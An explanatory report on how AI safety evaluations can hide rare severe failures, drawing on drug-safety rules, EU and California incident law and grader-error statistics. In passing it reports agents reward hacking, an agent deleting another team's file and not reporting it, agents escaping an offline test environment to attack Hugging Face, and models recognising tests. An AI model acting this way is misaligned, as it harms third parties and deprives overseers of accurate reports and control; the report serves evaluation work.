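# Reporting rare severe failures in AI safety evaluations

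## Why average safety scores can hide rare severe failures

A behavioral safety evaluation runs an AI model on set inputs or tasks and records whether its behavior causes harm or helps someone cause it. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Outside companies, universities and government institutes also run them, often on models already available to the public. Nearly all the models tested are language models, which write replies to prompts. Many also work as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer with access to files, other programs and sometimes the internet.

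Most safety tests report a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Because this percentage is an average over the whole test, it can improve while a rare, severe failure becomes more frequent. This might never matter for a model with few users, but a model that answers millions of requests a day will produce a one-in-ten-thousand failure hundreds of times a day.

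### From single runs to one number

A run is one complete trial of a model on one input or task. It may be a single question and reply or, in a test of agents, hundreds of steps that together count as one run. A grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each run is a failure. The failure rate is $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of failures and $n$ is the number of runs in which a failure could have occurred.

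In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford set out to standardize safety testing. They tested 24 language models on five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed items. The smallest has 100 plainly unsafe prompts, and the largest has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. A language model scores the replies in four of the five. Public results on these benchmarks had been patchy, and the group found none for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

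A grader can answer several questions about each reply instead of giving a single verdict. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 adversarial prompts (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt comes with its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for the grader. Scale Labs uses a panel of language models as graders for its leaderboard on this test. The test also pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one, to catch models that refuse too much.

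The grades are then averaged, usually in several layers, and each layer involves a choice of weights. Two ways of weighting the five Stanford benchmarks, which contain 98,324 items in total, ignore how much harm a failure would do. Pooling all the items makes the social bias questions 59% of the score and the 100 unsafe prompts 0.1%. Weighting each benchmark equally makes one of those unsafe prompts count as much as 585 bias questions.

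Averaging across kinds of harm can also hide severe failures. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested models in ten safety domains and found mean scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. Models did well in established domains such as misinformation, so a mean over all ten partly reflects how many easy domains the tester included. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that weights each of its dimensions equally. With three dimensions, a model that scored 100, 100 and 40 would get the same overall grade, 80, as a model that scored 80 on each.

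Even within one benchmark, very different failures can get the same mark. HarmBench, one of the Stanford five, covers requests about cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier marks each reply as safe or unsafe. A made-up news story and a usable recipe for a poison would both count as one unsafe reply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which covers 81 models, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the top that they barely separate the models. The models still differ in the content of their few unsafe replies, which the percentage doesn't show.

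### A composite index and a tracker that separates hazards

Two public leaderboards from December 2026 handle this in opposite ways. The first, Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmless requests are included because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first.

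In its simplest form a mean of this kind is

$$S = \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\,C, \qquad \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests, $C$ is the rate of answers to harmless ones and $\alpha$ is the weight on refusals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.7 and that the test has 1,000 harmful requests. A new version of the model now complies with five more of them, and all five are about weapons. $R$ falls by half a percentage point and $S$ by 0.35 points. If the new version also answers 1.2 points more of the harmless requests, its score ends up slightly higher than before.

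Artificial Analysis limits this problem by narrowing what its index covers. The index includes only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children, and omits bias, manipulation and other areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Failures are therefore seldom trivial. But the index tests whether models refuse requests and mostly leaves out harmful actions by agents. The company lists malicious tool calls as future scope.

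The other leaderboard, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, gives each model a separate figure for each of its 17 benchmarks, which cover nine risk areas, rather than a single score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has 1.4% for chemical misuse, 2.9% for biological misuse and 0.8% for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The mean of the three is 1.7%, but it would be hard to interpret because it combines different measures. The misuse figures are the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards within one attempt, while the reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated with no attacker present.

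Separate scores for each type of failure also show where models' rankings change from one risk to another, which a composite score would hide. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the seven models with the lowest reward hacking rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A buyer whose agents read email from strangers should probably use a different ranking from a buyer whose agents work unsupervised on a shared file system.

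Each of these figures is still an average. The reward hacking rate is a mean over 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that rate alone doesn't show whether it cheats consistently in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. The rate also doesn't measure how severe the cheating is. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That run adds no more to the rate than one in which an agent tampered with a scorer and harmed nobody.

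The format of a test can also affect the results. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that testing models with both single prompts and longer conversations gave a different ranking and a different view of the worst cases than using either format alone.

### Two invented models

For example, an evaluator runs models A and B 10,000 times each. Graders classify a failure as severe if the behavior meets a seriousness threshold written down before testing, and as mild otherwise.

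| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mild failures | 200 | 95 |
| Severe failures | 0 | 5 |
| All failures | 200 | 100 |
| Overall failure rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Observed severe failure rate | 0% | 0.05% |

By the overall rate B is twice as good as A. That comparison silently gives a severe failure the same weight as a mild one. Let a severe failure instead weigh $w$ times as much. A's total is then 200 and B's is $95 + 5w$, so B is worse when

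$$95 + 5w > 200, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 21.$$

Whether 21 is a high weight depends on what "mild" and "severe" mean. If a mild failure is a rude reply and a severe one is usable help with poisoning someone, almost everyone would set $w$ above 21. At $w = 1{,}000$, B's total is 5,095, about 25 times A's. If the severe failures are only somewhat worse than the mild ones, B may be the better model.

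The break-even weight grows as severe failures get rarer. If $s$ of B's 100 failures are severe, B is worse when the weight $w$ exceeds $1 + 100/s$. That threshold is 21 with five severe failures and 101 with one. An evaluator who adds a severity weight to the average therefore has to choose it most carefully when there is little data on severe failures. Reporting the number of severe failures separately leaves that choice to the reader. The average can still be reported beside it, since it is steadier for tracking common failures.

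B's observed severe rate is 5 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 500 severe failures. This estimate is rough because five is a small count, and another 10,000 runs could by chance have produced two or nine. It also assumes that real uses resemble the test runs, which is doubtful for a test full of adversarial prompts. Similarly, A's zero doesn't rule out a low severe rate, because a model with such a rate can easily get through 10,000 runs without a severe failure.

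Some testers already report severe failures separately. In *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, Naik (2026) ran 26,500 evaluations on seven models and reported 1,269 failures (4.8%), along with a separate count of 468 findings rated at least 8 out of 10 for severity. The study is self-published by one person and its severity scale is open to argument, but readers could not have worked out the number of severe findings from the overall failure rate.

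Severe failures have also occurred in real evaluations. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). According to Faisal, the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark and had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had both, within a month, reported models hacking into real organizations during routine pre-release tests. The public first learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, not from a benchmark score.

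### How drug safety divides the work

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. By the time regulators decide whether to approve a new drug, a few thousand people may have taken it in trials. That is generally enough to learn whether the drug works on average and which side effects are common, but too few to reliably detect rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that trials treating 3,000 people will include no cases.

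Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug's safety after they approve it. Doctors, patients and companies send in reports of suspected harm, called spontaneous reports, which come without a count of how many people were exposed. Safety staff search the pooled reports for signals, meaning evidence of a possible new harm that is strong enough to investigate but does not establish cause. For example, the diabetes drug troglitazone lowered blood sugar in trials, and US regulators approved it in 1997. Reports of liver failure followed once doctors prescribed it widely, and it was withdrawn from the US market in 2000.

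In both phases, serious adverse events (harmful events with a listed outcome such as death, threat to life, hospital admission or lasting disability) have their own table, separate from the average benefit. One reason is that harms and benefits have no common unit. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points on average and three patients out of 3,000 have liver failure, the three cases hardly change the average, and there is no obvious way to convert liver failure into points of blood pressure. Another reason is that the patients who are harmed may not be the ones who benefit. With a separate table, the people who decide on approval have to weigh the harms against the benefits openly. Model B's five severe failures would appear in such a table, and a reviewer would ask to see all five cases.

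### Where the comparison with drugs breaks

AI testing has some advantages over drug trials. Recruiting and following ten thousand patients takes years, while ten thousand short runs of a model may take an afternoon. A tester can also give a model the same input a thousand times from the same starting point, which no physician can do with a patient. Testers can therefore directly count events that are far too rare for a drug trial to measure, at least when runs are short and grading is cheap.

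A developer that serves a model from its own computers may also hold usage logs, which let it count all uses as well as the harmful ones. A drug company, by comparison, seldom knows how many people took a pill without harm. Anthropic drew on such records when its red team, which studies attacks, extracted 13,873 actions from accounts caught misusing its models and sorted them into 482 known attack techniques. However, those records cover only the accounts that the company identified, and nobody holds central logs for open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines.

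AI testers also have less time to gather evidence than drug testers, because a drug stays the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, while developers replace models within months or weeks. Gray Swan's list of newest reports has five models from two developers, dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. By the time there are enough incident reports to reveal a rare failure, the developer may have replaced the model that produced it, and nobody can be sure how much of the evidence applies to its successor.

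Rare model failures also differ from rare medical ones, such as liver failure, because attackers look for the prompts most likely to cause them. Gray Swan runs public attack competitions, and for one group of 26 models it counts 4,508 attackers and 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded. Only 1,179 of the attackers broke any of those models. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on the attackers as much as on the model, and it can jump overnight when someone posts a working method online.

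Finally, a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Anthropic makes this point about its own audits, and its researchers found signs in some runs that the model had recognized it was being evaluated. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. After one of the hacking incidents that Axios reported, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell at what point the agent had recognized that its actions were real, or how far it had treated the situation as fiction.

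## Deciding in advance what counts as a severe failure

To count severe failures separately, testers have to define "severe" before they see any results. Afterwards, it is too easy to argue that an embarrassing failure was only borderline. Drug regulators agreed on a written definition of serious side effects in the 1990s, and companies still use it.

### How drug trials define a serious event

The line comes from ICH E2A, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States completed in October 1994. Its US edition is the FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995); the FDA is the country's drug regulator. An adverse event is serious if, at any dose, it:

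- results in death
- is life-threatening
- requires admission to hospital or prolongs a stay there
- causes persistent or significant disability
- is a birth defect

Doctors can use their judgment to add other important medical events that endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. Examples include convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency. An event counts as "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if it might have killed the patient had it been worse.

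In medicine, severity means intensity, which is different from seriousness. A severe headache, for example, usually has no serious outcome. Cancer trials grade severity with the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). Grade 1 is mild and needs no treatment, grade 2 is moderate, grade 3 is severe or medically significant but not immediately life-threatening, grade 4 is life-threatening, and grade 5 is death.

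The two ideas overlap at the top of the scale, because a need for hospital admission is enough for grade 3. But grade 3 also includes events that meet none of the E2A criteria. For example, lymph node pain is grade 3 when it is severe and limits washing or dressing, but a few days of it would rarely count as serious. A trial that counted every event of grade 3 and above as serious would report too many. Doctors also still disagree about the grades. In ecancer's *Dermatologists and oncologists call for overhaul of widely used cancer side-effect grading* (2026), physicians at Mount Sinai warned that the current version of the scale may misclassify skin reactions.

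How fast a company must report a reaction also depends on whether the reaction was unexpected, meaning that its nature or severity doesn't match the existing product information. For an unapproved drug, that information is the investigator's brochure, the company's summary of what it knows about the drug. Only reactions that people have already observed count as expected, so the first case of a reaction is unexpected even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. A more specific or more severe form of a known reaction is also unexpected. For example, if the brochure lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a rapid and often fatal form, is unexpected.

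During a drug trial, a company has seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and eight more to send a full report. For other serious, unexpected reactions, it has 15 days. These deadlines apply even if the drug is only a reasonably plausible cause. Known serious reactions don't normally have to be reported this quickly, but a clinically important rise in their frequency may have to be.

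For drugs already on sale, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) has applied since March 2026. It keeps the same outcomes and the 15-day limit, and adds a useful default. A company that can't decide whether a reaction was expected must treat it as unexpected.

### Adapting the definition to AI

In this report, a failure is severe if it meets a threshold based on outcomes, no matter how alarming or polite the reply looks. Drug regulators would call such a failure "serious", but AI testers often use "severe" instead.

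E2A can't be applied to AI tests unchanged, though, because in a drug trial somebody took the drug, whereas in most AI tests nobody receives the output. Testers who kept E2A's rule against counting hypothetical harm would find almost no severe failures, so they have to grade the harm that would have followed if someone had received the output.

Testers can start by supposing that someone acts on the reply as written, or that an agent's action takes full effect, and asking what harm a competent reviewer would expect. The E2A outcomes cover injuries, so testers need to add financial loss and damage to property and infrastructure. Part of the rule against hypothetical harm still applies, because reviewers should grade the reply the model gave, not a worse one it might have given.

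Severity is best graded without considering how likely anyone is to act on the reply. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), a clinician graded each of the model's failures as if someone had carried out its recommendation without further review. Checking varies between hospitals, so a grade that depended on it would change from one customer to the next. Grades that assume no checking may, however, be too harsh for a hospital whose doctors check every recommendation.

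Reversibility matters more for agents than for drugs, because whether a command does lasting harm can depend on whether there is a backup. A written threshold can set a time limit, for instance by counting a failure as reversible only if someone could restore everything within a day from a backup that existed when the agent acted.

E2A's criteria apply to one patient at a time, but a single action by an agent can affect thousands of people. For example, an agent that emails a customer database to the wrong address exposes everyone in it. The threshold therefore needs a second criterion for smaller harms that reach many people. If a model instead gives the same bad advice to a thousand users, those are a thousand separate failures and should be counted in the failure rate.

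Finally, testers should record what prevented the harm. If a filter that ships with the product blocked the output, the complete product didn't fail, and a test of the product should log the run as intercepted. If only luck prevented the harm, such as the agent mistyping an address or someone happening to be watching, the run should count as severe. Similarly, some countries require reports of medication errors that never reached a patient (near misses), and the European Medicines Agency guideline waives the usual requirement to identify a patient in those reports.

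A threshold built this way might count a run as a severe failure if a reviewer would expect the output or action to cause

- any E2A outcome in at least one person,
- a loss above $100,000 that nobody could reverse within a day, or
- a lesser injury or loss to more than 1,000 people,

unless a safeguard that ships with the product stopped it. The figures are arbitrary, and each developer would have to choose and defend its own. Runs on which reviewers can't decide would count as severe, in line with the drug rule for doubtful cases.

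The table applies this threshold to the test run in which an agent deleted another team's file from a shared cache and to a failure from the medication study by Normand and colleagues.

| | Deleted file | Advice to stop verapamil |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it | The model recommended stopping the drug at once, missing that it was controlling the patient's heart rate |
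| Harm if it took effect | Delay and lost work, no injury | A racing heart, possibly hospital admission |
| Reversibility | Probably good, since a cache usually holds copies | Restarting the drug would help, but might not undo harm in the meantime |
| People affected | One team | One patient |
| What prevented harm | It was a test | The study used past records, and no patient received the advice |
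| Result | Not severe, unless the file was the only copy of something worth over $100,000 | Severe |

The clinician in the study also graded the verapamil advice as potentially severe. The deleted file is harder to classify. Many people would find the agent's conduct more worrying than a medical mistake, because it destroyed someone else's work without telling anyone and might delete a more important file next time. A threshold based only on outcomes misses that concern. E2A addresses a similar problem with its category of "important medical events", which can include a convulsion even if the patient goes home the same day. AI testers could likewise list behaviors that count as severe whatever the outcome, such as switching off a monitor or hiding a destructive action, provided that they write the list before the test.

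The idea of an unexpected reaction also applies to AI models. The closest equivalent to a drug's product information is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. If the system card warned only that the model sometimes gives wrong medical advice, the verapamil failure would still count as unexpected, just as fulminant hepatitis does when a drug's product information lists only hepatitis.

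### Legal thresholds in the EU and California

Lawmakers have set thresholds as well, for incidents that companies must report. In the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
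- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers only developers of the models trained with the most computing power. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known ones. The law's "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a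 way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | ICH E2A (drug trials) | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can harm to one person be enough? | Yes | Yes | Only after weight theft or loss of control |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes, except for deception of the developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
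| Faster deadline | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

It is unclear how much of the European duty already applies. Article 73 was due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Most duties in the Act's Chapter III now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may be unchanged. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days.

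Neither law would have required a report on the verapamil advice, because it reached no patient. If a patient had followed it and been hospitalized, the EU definition would probably apply, although Article 73 leaves most incidents with medical devices to the existing device rules. SB 53 would still not apply. Even the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test, might not qualify under SB 53. It would qualify only if it led to an injury or catastrophic losses, or if the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

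Both legal definitions mainly describe harm that has already happened, while a safety test is supposed to find the behavior earlier. A developer that used either definition as its test threshold would therefore find very little. No public record yet shows how companies interpret the Californian definition in practice. The first annual report from the state's emergency office to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

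### Where recent evaluations draw the line

Published evaluations set very different thresholds for failure, some so low that nearly every model fails. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counselors. A simulated client talked to each model for up to ten turns, and a language model graded the conversation from 1 to 5 for clinical severity. Any grade of 2 or more counted as a failure. If a conversation produced no failure, the system revised its approach and tried again, up to five times.

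By that standard, between 91.4% and 99.7% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Without the revisions, the range was 52.9% to 87.3%. These figures show that a persistent client can nearly always get a poor reply. The search stopped as soon as a conversation reached grade 2, so the figures are little help in estimating how often a model does something dangerous.

The grades in that study also depend more on the counselor's conduct than on the likely outcome. In one grade 2 example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counselor asks why the client feels that way without correcting the belief. In a grade 4 example, a client prefers herbal supplements to prescribed antidepressants, and the counselor replies that some people do. Untreated depression can be fatal, but someone who acts on the belief about overdoses could die within hours. A threshold based on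 outcomes might well reverse the two grades.

A much higher line appears in Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*. They gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 models and scored both the written reasoning and the final answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. A reply was unsafe if its highest score on any principle was at least 4. The highest score is what matters here, because the mean barely moves. The largest average gap between reasoning and answer, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.0278 points. If one principle goes from 1 in the answer to 5 in the reasoning, the mean over 20 principles differs by

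$$\frac{5-1}{20} = 0.2,$$

so one such prompt in seven would produce the whole gap. A difference of about half a point on one principle in every prompt would produce it too, without a single severe case.

Averaging scores across graders can also hide a severe failure. Li and colleagues used two language models as judges and applied the threshold to the mean of the two scores. If one judge gives a reply 5 and the other gives it 2, the mean is 3.5 and the reply counts as safe. When the aim is to find rare severe failures, a disagreement that large is a reason for someone to read the case.

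Other testers name the failure they are looking for instead of using a scale. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to interview psychiatric patients, then ran it on 256 simulated cases built to provoke unsafe behavior. One of the failures they counted was under-triage, which meant not directing a patient in a life-threatening crisis to emergency or urgent care. The trained model did this in 33 cases (12.9%), compared with 30.5% before training. The team reported these failures separately from a composite safety score, which rose from 0.357 to 0.672.

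The 12.9% is probably too low as a failure rate, because it is a share of all 256 cases, and the model could under-triage only patients who were in a crisis. If half of the patients were in a crisis, the model missed about 26% of the crises. In a separate set of 127 ordinary interviews, the trained model left at least one "critical" question unasked 60.6% of the time. The label "critical" can mislead, because the figure measures how complete the interviews were and includes omissions that would harm nobody.

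The medication study comes closest to the drug rules because it grades outcomes. Normand and colleagues had an OpenAI model review the records of 277 patients in England and found 178 failures among 148 of them. A clinician graded 48.3% of the failures as "no harm", 43.5% as mild and 7.5% as moderate. One was potentially severe and none was likely to cause death. Those percentages match counts of 71, 64, 11 and 1 out of 147, not 178, so the clinician may have given one grade per patient. Either way, the severe failure rate is 1 in 277 patients, or 0.36%. The researchers chose many complex cases, so that isn't the rate to expect among patients in general.

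### Weights, strict rankings and separate counts

Once each failure has a grade, testers still have to decide how to use the grades. They can give each one a weight and add them up, as in the comparison of the invented models A and B. This assumes that enough mild failures equal a severe one, and the total can depend heavily on a single judgment. Suppose that mild, moderate and severe failures in the medication study weigh 1, 10 and 100, and take the counts as 64, 11 and 1. The total is

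$$64 + 11\times 10 + 1\times 100 = 274.$$

If a second clinician rated the verapamil advice a moderate failure instead of a severe one, the total would fall by a third, to 184. If severe failures had a weight of 1,000, the same change in rating would cut the total by 84%.

Such changes of mind are likely. Experts agree fairly well on which risks matter but less well on individual cases. In the psychiatric study, at least 80% of a panel of clinicians endorsed each of 21 listed risks. Lee and colleagues found that annotators agreed least when a counselor passively went along with a harmful belief, as in the overdose example.

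High overall agreement doesn't show that raters agree on severe cases, because most cases are mild and raters agree on those easily. Two raters who each label 95% of replies harmless at random will still agree about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues checked their judges against three people on 80 samples and found that the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But so small a sample probably included few scores of 4 or 5, which are the scores that determine the count of severe failures.

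A strict ranking compares systems on severe failures first and uses milder ones only to break ties. It needs no weights, but it treats one severe failure as worse than any number of moderate ones. A system with one severe failure would rank below a system with no severe failures and 200 more moderate ones. Chance can also easily decide the order. If two systems both have a true severe failure rate of 1 in 277 and each is tested with 277 runs, their severe failure counts will differ about 69% of the time, and whenever they differ, one system will be ranked as safer.

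A separate count assumes less, because raters have to agree only on whether a case is above the line, and readers do any weighing themselves. Its weakness is that a failure causing one hospital admission counts the same as one causing fifty deaths if both are above the line. The count also depends heavily on where the line is. The medication study has 76 failures at mild or worse, 12 at moderate or worse, and one at severe. Testers can limit both problems by fixing the line in advance, publishing the number of failures at every grade and describing each severe case.

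## Grading errors and the review of individual cases

A written threshold defines a severe failure, but a grader still has to apply it to every run. In a large test the grader is usually a language model, because nobody can read a million transcripts. All graders make mistakes, and when severe failures are rare, grading mistakes can easily outnumber the failures.

### Why most flags can be false

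Two figures describe how well a grader works. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of runs without a failure that it flags. Many papers replace the false alarm rate with the specificity, which is one minus that rate.

Suppose that a model fails severely in 1 run out of 10,000, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, a million runs would give these results:

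| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged runs are real failures, and the raw failure rate of 1.01% is about 100 times the true rate of 0.01%. The grader classifies about 99% of runs correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half of the flagged runs to be real failures.

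Testers can overlook this if they check the grader on a convenient set of examples. On a set with equal numbers of failures and harmless runs, 99% of the same grader's flags would be correct. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that an unrealistic balance of cases can make performance look better than it is. Their framework comes from drug safety, where software searches millions of reports for the few that matter.

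False alarms also take time to review. One person would need about eight working weeks to read 10,089 flagged runs at two minutes each. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in hospital laboratories, recommends reporting this workload along with the share of alerts that are correct.

A second grader can reduce the number of flagged transcripts. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 81 real failures and about 100 false alarms would remain. But two language models will often misread the same transcript, such as one containing a violent scene from a novel. Very large searches need a second stage anyway. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic used a two-stage sweep to look for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. A first stage with a 1% false alarm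 rate would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million transcripts.

### Correcting the failure rate for grader errors

If testers know how often the grader errs, they can try to work back to the true failure rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the share of runs that the grader flags, $r$, which combines caught failures and false alarms:

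$$r = s\theta + f(1-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, this recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.010089-0.01}{0.9-0.01} = 0.0001.$$

But that requires knowing the false alarm rate exactly. If it is really 1% and testers take it to be 1.1%, the estimate becomes

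$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.010089-0.011}{0.9-0.011} \approx -0.001,$$

or about minus 10 failures in 10,000 runs, which is impossible. If they take it to be 0.9%, the estimate is 12 in 10,000, which is possible but twelve times too high.

To measure the false alarm rate precisely enough that the resulting standard error in $\hat\theta$ is half the true failure rate, people would have to label about five million harmless runs. Even knowing the rate exactly wouldn't be enough, because the number of false alarms in a million runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, which is more than the 90 real failures among the flags.

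Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. On a film dataset, where the grader's specificity was estimated from only three labels, three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false alarm rate of 3.2%. With those figures, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

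Graders may also make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such a mismatch causes larger errors in the corrected estimate when $s-f$ is smaller, so correction is riskiest with weak graders. The grader in the example is strong, with $s-f$ at 0.89, but the correction still fails because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate is ten times the failure rate.

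At such low rates, people should read every flagged run and discard the false alarms. Testers then no longer need the false alarm rate, and can divide the 90 confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 to get 100. Reviewers should judge each run before they see the grader's verdict. In the study of recommended titles, the labeling form displayed that verdict, which made people more likely to agree with it.

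### Finding the failures that a grader misses

Reviewers who read only the flagged runs can't tell how many failures the grader missed. If they confirm 90 failures, the full set of runs may contain 100 or 9,000.

Testers can check for missed failures by reading a random sample of the unflagged runs. If the grader misses a failure in one of every thousand unflagged runs, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of that size can therefore show, with little work, whether a grader misses a whole type of failure. In the example, though, only one unflagged run in 99,000 is a missed failure, so testers would have to read about 300,000 for the same chance of finding one.

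Reviewers can improve their odds of finding missed failures by reading more of the runs where a miss is likelier, such as those the grader scored just below its threshold. They then have to weight each failure they find by the inverse of the sampling rate for its group. If they read one in ten of the borderline runs and one in 200 of the rest, a missed failure counts as 10 in the borderline group and 200 elsewhere. A single missed failure found outside the borderline group would raise an estimate of 100 failures to 300.

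Testers can also plant known failures among the ordinary runs and count how many the grader flags. They can take these failures from past incidents or edit harmless transcripts to contain a severe failure. If the grader catches 180 of 200 planted failures, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. That interval assumes the planted failures resemble the real ones. Planted failures are often easier to spot, and Noren and colleagues list a lack of difficult positive examples as another common flaw in test sets.

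A close parallel in drug safety is the search for duplicate reports, which are separate reports of the same event in the same patient. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, worked with the World Health Organization's global database of 27 million drug reports. These form about 360 trillion possible pairs, so the team couldn't find enough duplicates by random sampling. Instead, they had people check random samples of the flagged pairs and measured sensitivity on already known duplicates, many of them from national regulators.

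For medicines, 54% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. The software caught between 40% and 86% of known duplicates, depending on which set the team used. One set came from the FDA's detection software, so its duplicates were probably easy for software to find. An AI grader's sensitivity could vary just as widely with the source of the planted failures, so testers would do well to use several.

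### Anthropic's self-assessment study

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a grader that Anthropic runs on real conversations. After each of Claude's replies, a short added instruction prompts the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

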